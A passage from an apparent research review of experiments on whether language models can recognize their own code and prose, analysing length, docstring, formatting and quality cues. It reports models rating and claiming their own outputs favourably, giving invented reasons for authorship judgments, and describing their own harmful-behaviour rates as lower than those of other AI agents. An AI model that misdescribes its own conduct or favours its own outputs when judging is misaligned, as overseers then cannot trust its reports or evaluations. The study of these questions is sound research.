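| GPT-5 | Gemini | 47% | 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
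| Claude Haiku | Gemini | 25% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek | Claude Haiku | 11% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 5% | 29.3% |
| Grok | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% |

Claude Haiku looks good at recognizing its own code when the rival is DeepSeek and bad at it when the rival is GPT-5. Its own code was the same in both tests, apart from a few dropped pairs, but how it compared with the rival's code changed. DeepSeek wrote shorter code than its three rivals, and it picked the rival's solution as its own about 70% of the time against each one. Choosing the shorter solution would have correctly identified DeepSeek's code in 94.4% of its pairs with GPT-5.

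Across the 14 combinations, accuracy correlates with the figures in the third column at r = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The slope is 0.54, so accuracy rises by 5.4 points for every 10-point rise in how often the evaluator's own code is longer. An evaluator with no idea who wrote what could produce a line like that. Let p be the probability that it picks the longer solution and L the share of pairs in which its own solution is longer. Then

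accuracy = p × L + (1 − p) × (1 − L)

The slope of this line is 2p − 1, so a slope of 0.54 means that the evaluator picks the longer solution 77% of the time (p = 0.77). Such an evaluator will score about 72% if its own code is longer in 90% of pairs, and about 28% if it is longer in 10%. The real scores were somewhat higher, at 79–84% for evaluators whose code was nearly always longer and 29–41% for those whose code was nearly always shorter.

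Barkhordar and Thapa treat the correlation as descriptive because the 14 results share evaluators and problems and are therefore not independent. The correlation stays between 0.90 and 0.96 when any one evaluator is left out. Barkhordar and Thapa also found that in 12 of the 14 combinations, the evaluator picked the longer solution in 59–87% of pairs.

Position also had some effect. DeepSeek chose solution A in 29% of its pairs with GPT-5, and Gemini did so in 75%, but averaging over the two positions changed no accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Rewording the question had a larger effect, raising DeepSeek's score against GPT-5 from 30.5% to 40.2% and Claude Haiku's from 31.5% to 39.0%. Both scores stayed below 50%, but DeepSeek gave the same answer under both wordings on only 57% of the pairs, so its individual choices are much less stable than its average.

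### Whether the cue is length or documentation

GPT-5 is the exception to the length pattern. Against Grok it scored 81.9%, which either of two rules could explain: choosing the longer solution, which scored 97.5%, or choosing the one with a docstring, which scored 91.8%. Against Claude Haiku, the two rules would give different scores. GPT-5's code was longer in 67% of those pairs, so choosing by length would have scored about 67%, but GPT-5 scored 47.9% and picked the longer solution half the time. All of GPT-5's solutions and nearly all of Claude Haiku's have docstrings, so looking for a docstring would rarely distinguish them. The same happened against Gemini, whose solutions also all have docstrings.

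The pairs with Grok support the same conclusion. Where only one solution had a docstring, GPT-5 picked that one 85.4% of the time. The totals imply that it was right in 25 of the 39 pairs (64%) where both had one, although its own code was longer in nearly every pair with Grok. With so few pairs, that result is compatible with guessing. But GPT-5's score also fell to chance when Barkhordar and Thapa removed documentation and other surface cues, even though its solutions were still usually longer.

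Length doesn't fully explain Claude Haiku's choices either. In its pairs with GPT-5, it picked the longer solution 51% of the time when that solution was its own and 78% of the time when it was GPT-5's. If length had been the only cue, the two rates would have been about the same. Something else also led it to choose GPT-5's code, possibly the type hints, which GPT-5 used more. The rule "choose the solution without type hints" correctly identifies Claude Haiku's code in 76.1% of these pairs.

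A high correlation with a rule doesn't prove that a model uses the rule. Docstrings, comments and extra checks for unusual inputs all add lines, so a model that looks only for docstrings, or only for careful error handling, will seem to prefer length. A model that knows it documents its code, and recognizes it that way, would produce the same correlation. Pairs on which two rules disagree can help, as with GPT-5 and Claude Haiku, but firmer evidence requires changing one feature and leaving the rest alone.

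A rule's higher score does not prove that a model lacks every other ability. GPT-5 could have a weak sense of its own style that happens to be right about 80% of the time against Grok. The results against documented rivals make that unlikely, because such a sense should have helped there too. No evaluator beat the best rule in any of the 14 combinations.

The code contained enough information to identify which model wrote it. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier on overlapping strings of two to five characters and gave it the same two-way choices. It separated GPT-5's code from Gemini's in every pair and from Claude Haiku's in 99.2% of pairs, though GPT-5 itself did no better than guessing on the Claude Haiku pairs. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar gap when language models had to tell human from AI writing. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations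 separated the two kinds of text well in every model and dataset, but the models' own answers didn't reflect the difference, and several models tended to put the texts in the wrong class.

### Judging one solution at a time

In Barkhordar and Thapa's individual test, evaluators judged one solution at a time, so they couldn't compare the lengths of two solutions. Their balanced accuracy was between 49.4% and 58.2% in all 15 combinations of model and problem set.

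The models differed mainly in how often they said "yes". GPT-5 never did, and Claude Haiku said it to at most 6% of solutions, whoever had written them, while Grok and Gemini said it to between 58% and 97%. Only two results stayed above chance after a correction for the number of tests, and both were Grok's. The better one was on DS-1000, where Grok said "yes" to 89% of its own solutions and 72% of the others'.

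In pairs, DeepSeek claimed Claude Haiku's and Gemini's heavily documented code about 70% of the time. When it saw MBPP solutions by the same three models one at a time, it claimed 38% of its own and 29% of theirs. This difference is not significant after the correction, but it runs opposite to the paired result. If DeepSeek simply mistook long docstrings for its own style, it should have claimed the documented solutions more often here too. Its errors in the paired test seem to depend on seeing a barer and a fuller solution side by side.

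A text's length can also affect whether a model claims to have written it, without helping the model recognize its own writing. Bai and colleagues gave ten models prose of about 100 or 500 words and asked, yes or no, whether they had written it. Average accuracy fell from 82.1% on the short texts to 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should offer more clues to the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" to the short texts and "yes" to the long ones. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all samples.

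### Picking the best answer instead of one's own

The quality heuristic is one possible explanation for why DeepSeek claims code that looks so little like its own. Documentation makes code look more careful, and models might claim chat answers with headers and bold labels because that formatting has the same effect.

The idea goes back to the "security questions" experiment by Davidson and colleagues. They tested ten models (three versions of Claude 3, two of Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Command R+ and Mixtral 8x22B), each of which gave more than 45,000 verdicts. When choosing between two answers, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. In other pairings too, both models tended to choose the stronger model's answer. The resulting order looked much like a public ranking by general knowledge,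 except that GPT-4 was out of place.

To test this, Davidson and colleagues limited answers to 100 or 250 words, which made their lengths similar, and the order largely remained. So in these prose answers, unlike in the code experiment, a preference for longer text is not enough to explain the results. They also replaced the question "which did you write?" with "which do you prefer?" and got the same overall pattern.

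In another experiment, they hid the question behind the answers, or paired answers to two different questions. With unrelated answers, many models' choices moved towards 50%, most noticeably those of Llama 3 8B. The quality reading predicts this, since it is hard to say which of two answers is better when they address different questions. A model that knows its own habits should do better, because it can look for its usual opener or layout whatever the topic. But a difference in style is also easier to see when two texts have the same content, so the experiment doesn't rule out the use of style.

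Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4 label the answers that began with a preamble, such as "What a great question!", or with some form of refusal. The table shows how often six of the models identified their own answer under the 100-word limit, both when it began in one of these ways and when it didn't.

| Model | Plain answer | With a preamble | With a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
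| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |

Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Claude 3 Opus often gave a soft refusal and then answered anyway. Both recognized such answers more often than their plain ones, though they also picked out their plain answers more often than chance. It would be odd to call a refusal the best answer, so these two models may have used some knowledge of their habits. An opener made no clear difference to GPT-3.5 or Command R+ here, and when answers had no length limit, GPT-3.5 recognized its own less often with a preamble (24%) than without (32%). These results are correlational. A question that provokes a refusal from one model may also differ from other questions in ways that make the answers easier to tell apart.

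Davidson and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes from preference training, in which developers show a model many answers and train it towards the ones that people like. The model may then treat any answer that people would rate highly as the kind it writes, even one that it would be very unlikely to produce. If different developers rely on similar groups of raters, their models will agree about which answers are best. The researchers present this as conjecture because they had no objective measure of answer quality.

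In a separate task, Barkhordar and Thapa showed models pairs of code solutions and asked which was better, without mentioning authorship. They told the models to judge correctness first and to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless these affected correctness. Eight of the combinations in the paired test have figures for both authorship and quality, so the models' answers to the two questions can be compared.

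| Evaluator and rival | Claims its own solution | Rates its own solution as better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, DeepSeek | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 81.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5, DeepSeek | 78.8% | 70.9% |
| Gemini, Claude Haiku | 64.1% | 54.1% |
| Claude Haiku, Gemini | 39.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek, Claude Haiku | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek, GPT-5 | 30.5% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek, Gemini | 29.3% | 38.4% |

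In every row, the authorship and quality figures are on the same side of 50%. A model that identifies its rival's code as its own also tends to rate that code as better. The authorship figures are further from 50% in seven of the eight rows, perhaps because the models were told to disregard documentation only in the quality question.

The models don't seem to have fully disregarded documentation. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude Haiku rated that solution as better in 84% of comparisons between its own code and DeepSeek's, and in 76% of comparisons between Gemini's and DeepSeek's. The table is therefore consistent with the quality heuristic, in which a model decides that code is good and then concludes that it must be its own. But documentation could also influence the answers about quality and authorship separately.

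### Recognition and quality across 21 models

St. Amand and colleagues tested the quality heuristic on a larger scale. Depending on the condition, they used 13 to 21 models from seven providers, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. The models responded to 250 prompts from four areas: summaries of how-to articles, general chat, sensitive questions and programming. They then answered questions about authorship and nearly identically worded questions about quality. For pairs of responses, the quality question was which one they would rate higher.

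How often a model preferred its own text was closely related to how often it claimed to have written it. When models compared pairs of texts, a linear fit on preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in claims, depending on the area (R² of 0.61 to 0.89). When they judged single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. The single-text test pushes both measures towards 50%, which leaves less variation to explain and by itself weakens the correlation.

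A second analysis measured quality with Elo scores from the website Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of the votes. In the paired test, an evaluator's accuracy at identifying its own text rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it was ahead of the rival. On the average line, accuracy is about 60% against an equally rated rival, 90% against a rival 200 points weaker and 30% against one 200 points stronger. Across the paired and individual tests, the gap in Elo explained 23–34% of the variation in each evaluator's accuracy within an area.

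This leaves much unexplained, and St. Amand and colleagues take the results at equal Elo as a sign that some models have practical recognition ability. When the candidate texts were in the user's message, 21 of 23 evaluator configurations had an estimated accuracy above 50% against an equally rated rival in pairs, and 19 of 23 did with single texts. (Some models count twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.) The whole 95% interval was above 50% for 17 of the 21 in pairs and for all 19 with single texts.

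| Evaluator | Pairs, equal Elo | Single texts, equal Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when they could compare two texts. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 had about 60% balanced accuracy on single texts, higher than any model achieved in Barkhordar and Thapa's individual test on code.

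However, an evaluator may still rate two texts with equal Elo differently, because Elo reflects the average user's taste and a model may rate its own kind of answer more highly than users do. If Qwen 3.0 80B does this, it will pick its own text over an equally rated rival's even without recognizing it. This explanation is hard to rule out because the answers about authorship and quality match closely when texts are shown in pairs.

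The researchers also looked at pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. The correlation between a model's own Elo score and its accuracy in pairs dropped from between 0.58 and 0.80 to between 0.03 and 0.27. Much of the stronger models' advantage may therefore come from usually being compared with weaker ones. Some models still scored above chance on these pairs, but few pairs remained, and a larger share of them involved two models from the same developer.

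These results do not isolate the effect of formatting, because St. Amand and colleagues did not measure which features of a text led a model to claim authorship, or control for length or correctness. A strong model's answers may have both more structure and better content than a weak one's. Markdown is an unlikely explanation for one result, however. Qwen 3.0 80B identified its own summaries about 95% of the time, even though the researchers had asked for a single long paragraph and no other text, which rules out headers and bullets if the models complied. It may have relied on length, wording or quality instead.

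### A terse model against a heavily formatted rival

If models recognize themselves by their own style, a model that writes bare code should pick the bare solution and score above 50% against a rival that documents everything. If models claim whatever looks better, it should pick the documented solution and score below 50%. For a model that documents heavily, both explanations predict the same choice. GPT-5's 81.9% against Grok is therefore consistent with both, but the results for Grok and DeepSeek can distinguish between them.

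Grok scored 41.1% against GPT-5, and DeepSeek scored around 30% against all three of its rivals. On these pairs, neither model effectively used knowledge of its own style, assuming it had any. The quality heuristic and the cruder rule that the longer solution is one's own both predict scores like these. The code experiment can't separate the two, because the longer solutions usually also had more documentation and the models tended to rate them as better. Pairing a well-documented wrong solution with a correct one without documentation would be more informative. Barkhordar and Thapa know which solutions passed their tests, but they break down only the quality judgments by correctness.

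Both explanations can also be true of the same model. Claude 3 Opus preferred its own answers to those of weaker models, as the quality heuristic predicts, and did so more often when its own answers had one of its characteristic openers. A model might look for its own habits when they are noticeable and judge by quality otherwise.

The balance may be different in newer models. Four of Barkhordar and Thapa's five evaluators were small, fast or older models, and their solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the developer behind 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, from a single text and without examples. That is far better than any result in the code experiment, although they asked evaluators which model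 had written the text, not whether they had written it themselves.

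## What models believe about their own and other families' styles

To recognize its own writing by style, a model needs correct beliefs about who writes in which style. In this section, "belief" means only a tendency in a model's answers, such as linking docstrings with the name Claude.

Asking a model which of two texts it wrote reveals little about its beliefs about style, because it may pick whichever looks better. Asking which text a named author wrote reveals more, because a researcher can repeat the question with a different name and compare the answers.

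### Matching Python solutions to named models

Barkhordar and Thapa did this with their short Python problems. They showed a judge two solutions, named both authors and asked which solution a particular author had written. The names were identifiers such as "anthropic/claude-haiku-4.5", which showed the developer and version. The researchers ran 17 combinations of judge, author pair and the author asked about, with GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Grok-Code-Fast-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges.

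Accuracy ranged from 7.8% to 81.6%. The best result came from Grok-Code-Fast-1, which was asked to pick out Claude Haiku 4.5's code from pairs that also included DeepSeek-V3's. Haiku's solutions are much longer, and always choosing the longer one would have scored 89.0%.

Only one result clearly beat every simple rule. When shown pairs of solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex picked out Gemini's 76.2% of the time, while the best rule scored 52.9%. Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex may recognize the style of GPT-5, a model from its own family, and not Gemini's. GPT-5 picked its own solution in only 45.1% of its pairs with Gemini, though the two results aren't exactly comparable because only the named-author prompt told the judge who the rival was. Grok-Code-Fast-1 scored 40.4% on the same task as GPT-5.3-Codex, so the judges didn't all associate the same style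 with Gemini.

The lowest score was 7.8%, when GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick out Claude Opus 4.6's code from pairs in which the other solution was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Always choosing the solution without a docstring would have been right 98.4% of the time.

### Right, swapped or the same answer twice

In five cases, Barkhordar and Thapa asked a judge two questions about each pair of solutions, such as which one Opus wrote and which one Gemini wrote. If the judge picks a different solution for each model, it has either matched both names correctly or swapped them. If it picks the same solution for both, it has contradicted itself, because each model wrote only one. Random guessing would produce 25% correct matches, 25% swaps and 50% repeated answers.

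| Judge | Pair | Both names right | Names swapped | Same solution for both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | 60.8% | 10.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | 26.2% | 43.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | 29.0% | 44.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.0% | 68.1% | 24.9% |

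On the Opus pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex swapped the names 68.1% of the time, which confirms that it could tell the two styles apart.

The remaining 24.9% are informative too. A judge's accuracy for one author is the sum of two shares:

accuracy for X = share with both names right + share where it picks X's solution for both names

GPT-5.3-Codex identified both solutions correctly in 7.0% of cases. It gave both names to Gemini's documented solution in another 24.1%, and to Opus's solution in only 0.8%. Its accuracy was therefore 31.1% when asked about Gemini and 7.8% when asked about Opus. The judge seems to have had some tendency to pick documented code whichever name it was given, in addition to its mistaken idea of who documents code.

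Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that tendency much more clearly. Given pairs of code solutions by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, it mostly picked Haiku's, whichever model it was asked to identify. It therefore scored 77.3% when asked about Haiku but 27.1% when asked about DeepSeek. If a study had asked only about Haiku, the result would have looked like knowledge of Claude's style.

The Qwen and MiMo results are harder to explain. Accuracy was between 39.7% and 43.3% in all five runs, and four remained significantly below chance after correction for multiple tests. The two models write similar code, and the best simple rule, based on type hints, scored only 56.9%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex still chose different solutions for the two names in 70–73% of pairs, more often than they would have by guessing, and they swapped the names more often than they got them right. Barkhordar and Thapa don't identify the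 feature the judges used.

### Why Opus got credit for the documented code

The mistake about Opus could come from a stereotype of the Claude family. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a docstring in 98% of its solutions to the same problems, while Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 257, or 3%, so docstrings are a poor cue for Claude models in general. Barkhordar and Thapa deliberately included models released close to or after the judges, and a judge could have learned the style of these models only from earlier members of the family. The 3% figure comes from a prompt that allowed comments without asking for them, and Opus may well document its code when asked.

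The other explanation is that the judge associates each name with a level of quality. If it treats Claude Opus as the stronger model, it may attribute the more polished-looking solution to Opus. The rival's identifier contained "flash-lite", which suggests a small, fast model. A judge that picked the better-looking solution under any name wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would give the same answer twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, instead of swapping the names.

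Both explanations predict that the judge will attribute the documented code to Opus, and Barkhordar and Thapa say that their design can't distinguish between the two. A better test would pair Claude Haiku with a stronger model from a family known for writing code with little documentation. A judge relying on the stereotype would then attribute the documented solution to Haiku, while one relying on the belief about quality would attribute it to the stronger model.

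### A stray marker and a mistake in the prompt

Some clues to which model wrote a piece of code are unrelated to its coding style. The prompt for the Python problems required models to put their code between an opening and a closing marker. Codestral 2508, a coding model from Mistral, ended 79 of its 257 answers with a second opening marker instead of the closing one, which left a stray line in the code. When GPT-5 had to distinguish Codestral's code from GPT-5.3-Codex's, it was right on 72.2% of the items with the stray line and 50.0% of the others.

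GPT-5 had probably not learned that Codestral makes this mistake. It may have reasoned that an OpenAI model was less likely to make it, which would be another belief about quality based on a name, though a correct one here. The overall score of 57.3% was above the best rule's 51.0% but not significantly above chance after correction. None of the seven rules covered stray markers, so scoring above all of them doesn't prove that a judge has a deeper sense of style.

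An early version of the named-author prompt contained a more serious giveaway, since it always named the author of solution A first. It told the judge that each of the two named models had written one solution and that "order is randomized". The researchers had randomized the order of the solutions, but the names moved with them, so a judge could get every answer right without reading the code.

Barkhordar and Thapa had made ten runs before they noticed that the order of the names could give away the answer. Eight runs scored 86–99%, including 98.8% for GPT-5 at finding DeepSeek's code. The other two scored 31.0% and 19.9%, which the researchers think may be because the judges used the name order in reverse. A preference for longer code could also explain the low scores, since both were for finding DeepSeek's terse code, and the same judges scored above 92% when asked to find the other author's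 code. The researchers excluded all ten runs and from then on randomized the order of the names separately from the order of the code samples.

### Ten candidates and a few favourites

Bai and colleagues set a harder task in October 2025. Each of ten models wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from 20 prompts for essays, explanations and descriptions. Every model had to answer the yes/no question about its own authorship and also pick each text's author from a list. The list had three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and one model from each of seven other developers (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4).

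The ten models attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 was a frequent guess regardless of who wrote the text, while Grok tended to guess Claude. Only five of the models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and four did so for a long one.

This bias doesn't by itself explain why accuracy was only 10.3–10.9%. With ten authors who wrote equally many texts,

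accuracy = (1/10) × the sum, over all authors, of P(judge names the author | the author wrote the text)

If a judge's guesses don't depend on who wrote the text, its accuracy is exactly 10%, because its probabilities of naming each of the ten models add up to 1. This is true whether it spreads its guesses evenly or always answers "GPT-4.1". A judge that favours some models can still do much better if its guesses depend on the author. For example, if 97.7% of its guesses go to the four GPT and Claude models, it identifies every text by those four correctly, and its few remaining guesses are also right, its accuracy is about 42%. The real judges scored far below that, so they were poor even at recognising texts by the models they favoured.

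To check whether the models had misunderstood the task, Bai and colleagues added a hint that one of the ten listed models had written the text. GPT-4.1's F1 score on the yes/no question improved somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In the naming task, accuracy remained around 10%, and five models named themselves. The hint was unlikely to help there because the ordinary prompt already included the list. It also gave no examples of the candidates' writing, so a model that didn't already know their styles had no way to learn them.

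The result may not apply to newer models. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the developer with near-perfect accuracy. They could not have done this without largely correct beliefs about how each developer's models write, although identifying a developer is easier than identifying an exact model.

### Reputation as a substitute for style

Four of the ten models (GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM) also produced reasoning before they answered. Bai and colleagues used a language model to label their reasoning about the long texts. All four often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier models and associated them with good writing. A well-written text would therefore suggest one of these names, whichever model wrote it.

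Models treated model names as evidence of quality. GLM reasoned that a "flash" model might prioritize speed over depth, and GPT-4.1-mini was dismissed in some reasoning as less sophisticated. Claude thought that Chinese models might have "slightly different patterns" but did not specify them. These remarks make the second explanation of the Opus error more plausible, though they come from other models and concern prose.

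Mistaken beliefs about which models exist also interfered with self-recognition. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" on the list as a fake name because it thought OpenAI hadn't released such a model. When it did, it couldn't name itself as the author, however well it knew its own style.

When Bai and colleagues asked each model ten times who it was, GLM identified itself as Claude in half of its answers, while the other models always named the right family. The researchers suggest that GLM mistakes itself for Claude and associates Claude with good writing, so it attributes good writing to itself. That would explain why it labelled nearly half of all texts as its own in the yes/no test. The explanation fits the reasoning they read, but they didn't test it, for example by telling GLM which model it was.

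GPT-5 made one of the few specific claims about style when it remarked, of a text by Gemini, that Claude often uses "not merely X but Y". When Bai and colleagues counted "not merely" in the long texts, Gemini used it most, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such habit. They suggest that GPT-5 either made up the link or had never seen the phrase correctly credited in its training data. However, their count covers only one Claude model. Since Haiku and Opus differ so much in their docstrings, the remark may reflect a habit of another Claude version.

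### Telling two authors apart without knowing which is oneself

The self-recognition task in AwarenessBench, from September 2026, tests separately whether a model can tell two styles apart and whether it knows which one is its own. Li and colleagues show a model its own continuation of a text beside the human original. For the "who" question, the model must identify which of the two authors it is. For the "groups" question, it must match a new pair of texts to the same two authors.

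A model can answer the "groups" question from the examples in the prompt alone, but not the "who" question. To answer "who", it needs only a general idea of how AI text differs from human text, because the other author is human.

AwarenessBench combines "who" questions and "groups" questions into one score, which can hide the difference between them, for example if each kind makes up half of the items.

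| Invented model | "Groups" questions right | "Who" questions right | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches styles, guesses which is its own | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Matches styles, always takes the human for itself | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second model separates the styles perfectly but has a false belief about itself, much like GPT-5.3-Codex with Opus and Gemini. It gets the same combined score as a model that cannot tell the styles apart.

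### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

A researcher could also ask a model how it writes, but there is reason to doubt that the answer would be about that particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour. The study covers behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and misusing tools, but not writing style.

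In the sycophancy test, for example, the researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. The model then had to predict its own rate for each subject. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so predictions unrelated to the model's behaviour score 0. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions didn't show where it would drop correct answers more often.

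Across nine such tests and twelve model configurations, models' predictions of their own behaviour from a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. When the models could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well, at 0.28. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly, at 0.35 on average, with other models' predictions about themselves.

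Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly relied on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They suggest that models learn this from text about AI assistants, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, predictions from the exact questions still added a little information (a partial correlation of 0.12), but some of that could come from reading the questions well rather than self-knowledge.

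Newer models did not describe their own styles clearly more accurately. On four of the tests, the correlation between self-description and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models consistently predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. If they judged their own writing as favourably, they would tend to claim good habits whether or not they had them.

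The same kind of test would suit style, since the share of solutions with a docstring is also a rate of behaviour. A general belief that AI models document their code would be right for GPT-5 but wrong for DeepSeek-V3.

### What a wrong explanation leaves open

Models' explanations of their authorship judgments have long been unreliable. In 2024, Ackerman and Panickssery asked the chat version of Llama3-8b for its reasons. Of two news summaries it had not written, the model denied writing one because it was brief and straightforward, and claimed the other because it was concise and straightforward. It also described the second as four lines of under 20 words each, but the summary had three sentences, all longer than that.

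The model was also wrong about its habits. Shown a recipe it had written, it said it doesn't usually provide specific recipes. Ackerman and Panickssery concluded that it was making up its reasons. Even so, in all four of their collections, when the model judged texts one at a time, it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own texts than for human ones more often than chance.

A model's stated reason can be wrong about the text or about its author. Llama's claim about the four short lines misdescribed the text. GPT-5 was right that the text contained "not merely" but wrong about who wrote it. Neither error shows whether the feature affected the answer. GPT-5 may have named Claude because of the phrase, in which case its false belief explains the mistake, or it may have settled on Claude because the text was well written and mentioned the phrase afterwards.

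So a model can give a wrong explanation and still have used the cue it names. If GPT-5.3-Codex had explained its choices by saying that Claude writes docstrings, it would have been wrong about Opus 4.6, but docstrings could still have determined its answers. A model can also use a cue it never mentions. Barkhordar and Thapa accepted only "A" or "B", so GPT-5 gave no reasons, but its accuracy was 22 points higher when Codestral's stray marker was present. Even a correct explanation doesn't prove that a model used the cue, since it can describe a real difference between two texts and choose for some other reason.

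The reasons models give for their answers are still useful for forming hypotheses. They can reveal beliefs that scores don't show, such as GPT-5's idea that its own name on the list was fake. They can also suggest that an answer reflects caution more than inability. In one yes/no test, GPT-5 wrote that it was leaning towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". This is a reason to test recognition with a method that doesn't require the model to claim authorship.

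A researcher could test GPT-5's remark about "not merely" by replacing the phrase and changing nothing else. If GPT-5 named Claude because of the phrase, it should name Claude less often after the change.

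## Stripping formatting, openers and documentation: what recognition remains

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by removing it from the texts and repeating the authorship question. If the score drops to chance, the model probably relied on that cue, but if the score stays about the same, the model must be using something else.

### Asking for plain text or deleting the structure

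A researcher who wants answers without formatting can ask the model for plain text or delete the formatting afterwards. A model told to avoid Markdown may also change the content of its answer, and it may keep some of its habits, as Freeburg found with em dashes. Because the model wouldn't normally write this way, knowing its usual style helps it less in the test.

Deletion keeps the original words in their original order, so the researcher can compare scores on the same texts before and after. However, it leaves traces of the structure, as this invented answer about the kettle shows:

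```
Certainly! Here's how to descale a kettle:

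## What you need
- **White vinegar:** enough to half-fill the kettle
- **Water:** the same amount

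## Steps
1. **Mix:** Pour the vinegar and water into the kettle.
2. **Boil:** Bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour.
3. **Rinse:** Empty the kettle and rinse it twice.

Let me know if you have any questions!
```

Without the Markdown symbols, the opener and the closing offer, it becomes:

```
What you need
White vinegar: enough to half-fill the kettle
Water: the same amount
Steps
Mix: Pour the vinegar and water into the kettle.
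Boil: Bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour.
Rinse: Empty the kettle and rinse it twice.
```

This was still obviously a formatted list. Two lines are bare titles, and the other five each have a label, a colon and a short instruction or phrase. Joining the lines into one paragraph doesn't hide this, because it leaves stretches like "the same amount Steps Mix: Pour the vinegar". The researcher could delete the titles and labels too, but some of them carry content. Without its label, the second ingredient is just "the same amount". Turning the list into proper sentences would hide the list format, but it would also change the wording and add the style of whoever rewrites it.

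Cues that remain after stripping may help a classifier. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) tested how well different features identify which of three models wrote a worked solution to a problem. Formatting features alone gave 94.1% accuracy on the original solutions and 72.2% after the study normalized their style, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With rhetorical markers, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 79.7%.

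Researchers can also leave a cue in place and compare texts that have it with texts that don't. Desai and colleagues did this when they asked models to identify the human authors of research papers. They deleted bylines, email addresses and other direct clues, but kept self-citations and reported accuracy by the number of them. This method keeps the texts natural, but the groups may differ in other ways. Authors who cite themselves often may also work in narrower fields, which would make them easier to identify anyway.

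### Openers and length in the first experiments

Panickssery and colleagues standardized the punctuation and capitalization of their news summaries before running any test. There are no scores for the original summaries, so nobody can tell how much formatting would have added to GPT-4's 73.5%.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the chat model Llama3-8b-Instruct with and without a control for length. They used four datasets: CNN and XSUM news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles (DOLLY), and continuations of texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). After removing obvious giveaways such as an initial "Sure,", they noticed that Llama's texts usually differed in length from the human texts.

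| Collection | Median length of Llama's text relative to the human one | Pairs in which Llama's text was longer |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.5 | 98% |
| XSUM | 1.5 | 96% |
| SAD | 1.4 | 83% |
| DOLLY | 0.71 | 32% |

On the CNN summaries, always choosing the longer text would have given the right answer 98% of the time. This rule would have worked equally well for telling Llama's CNN summaries from GPT-3.5's, but not from GPT-4's, which were about as long as Llama's.

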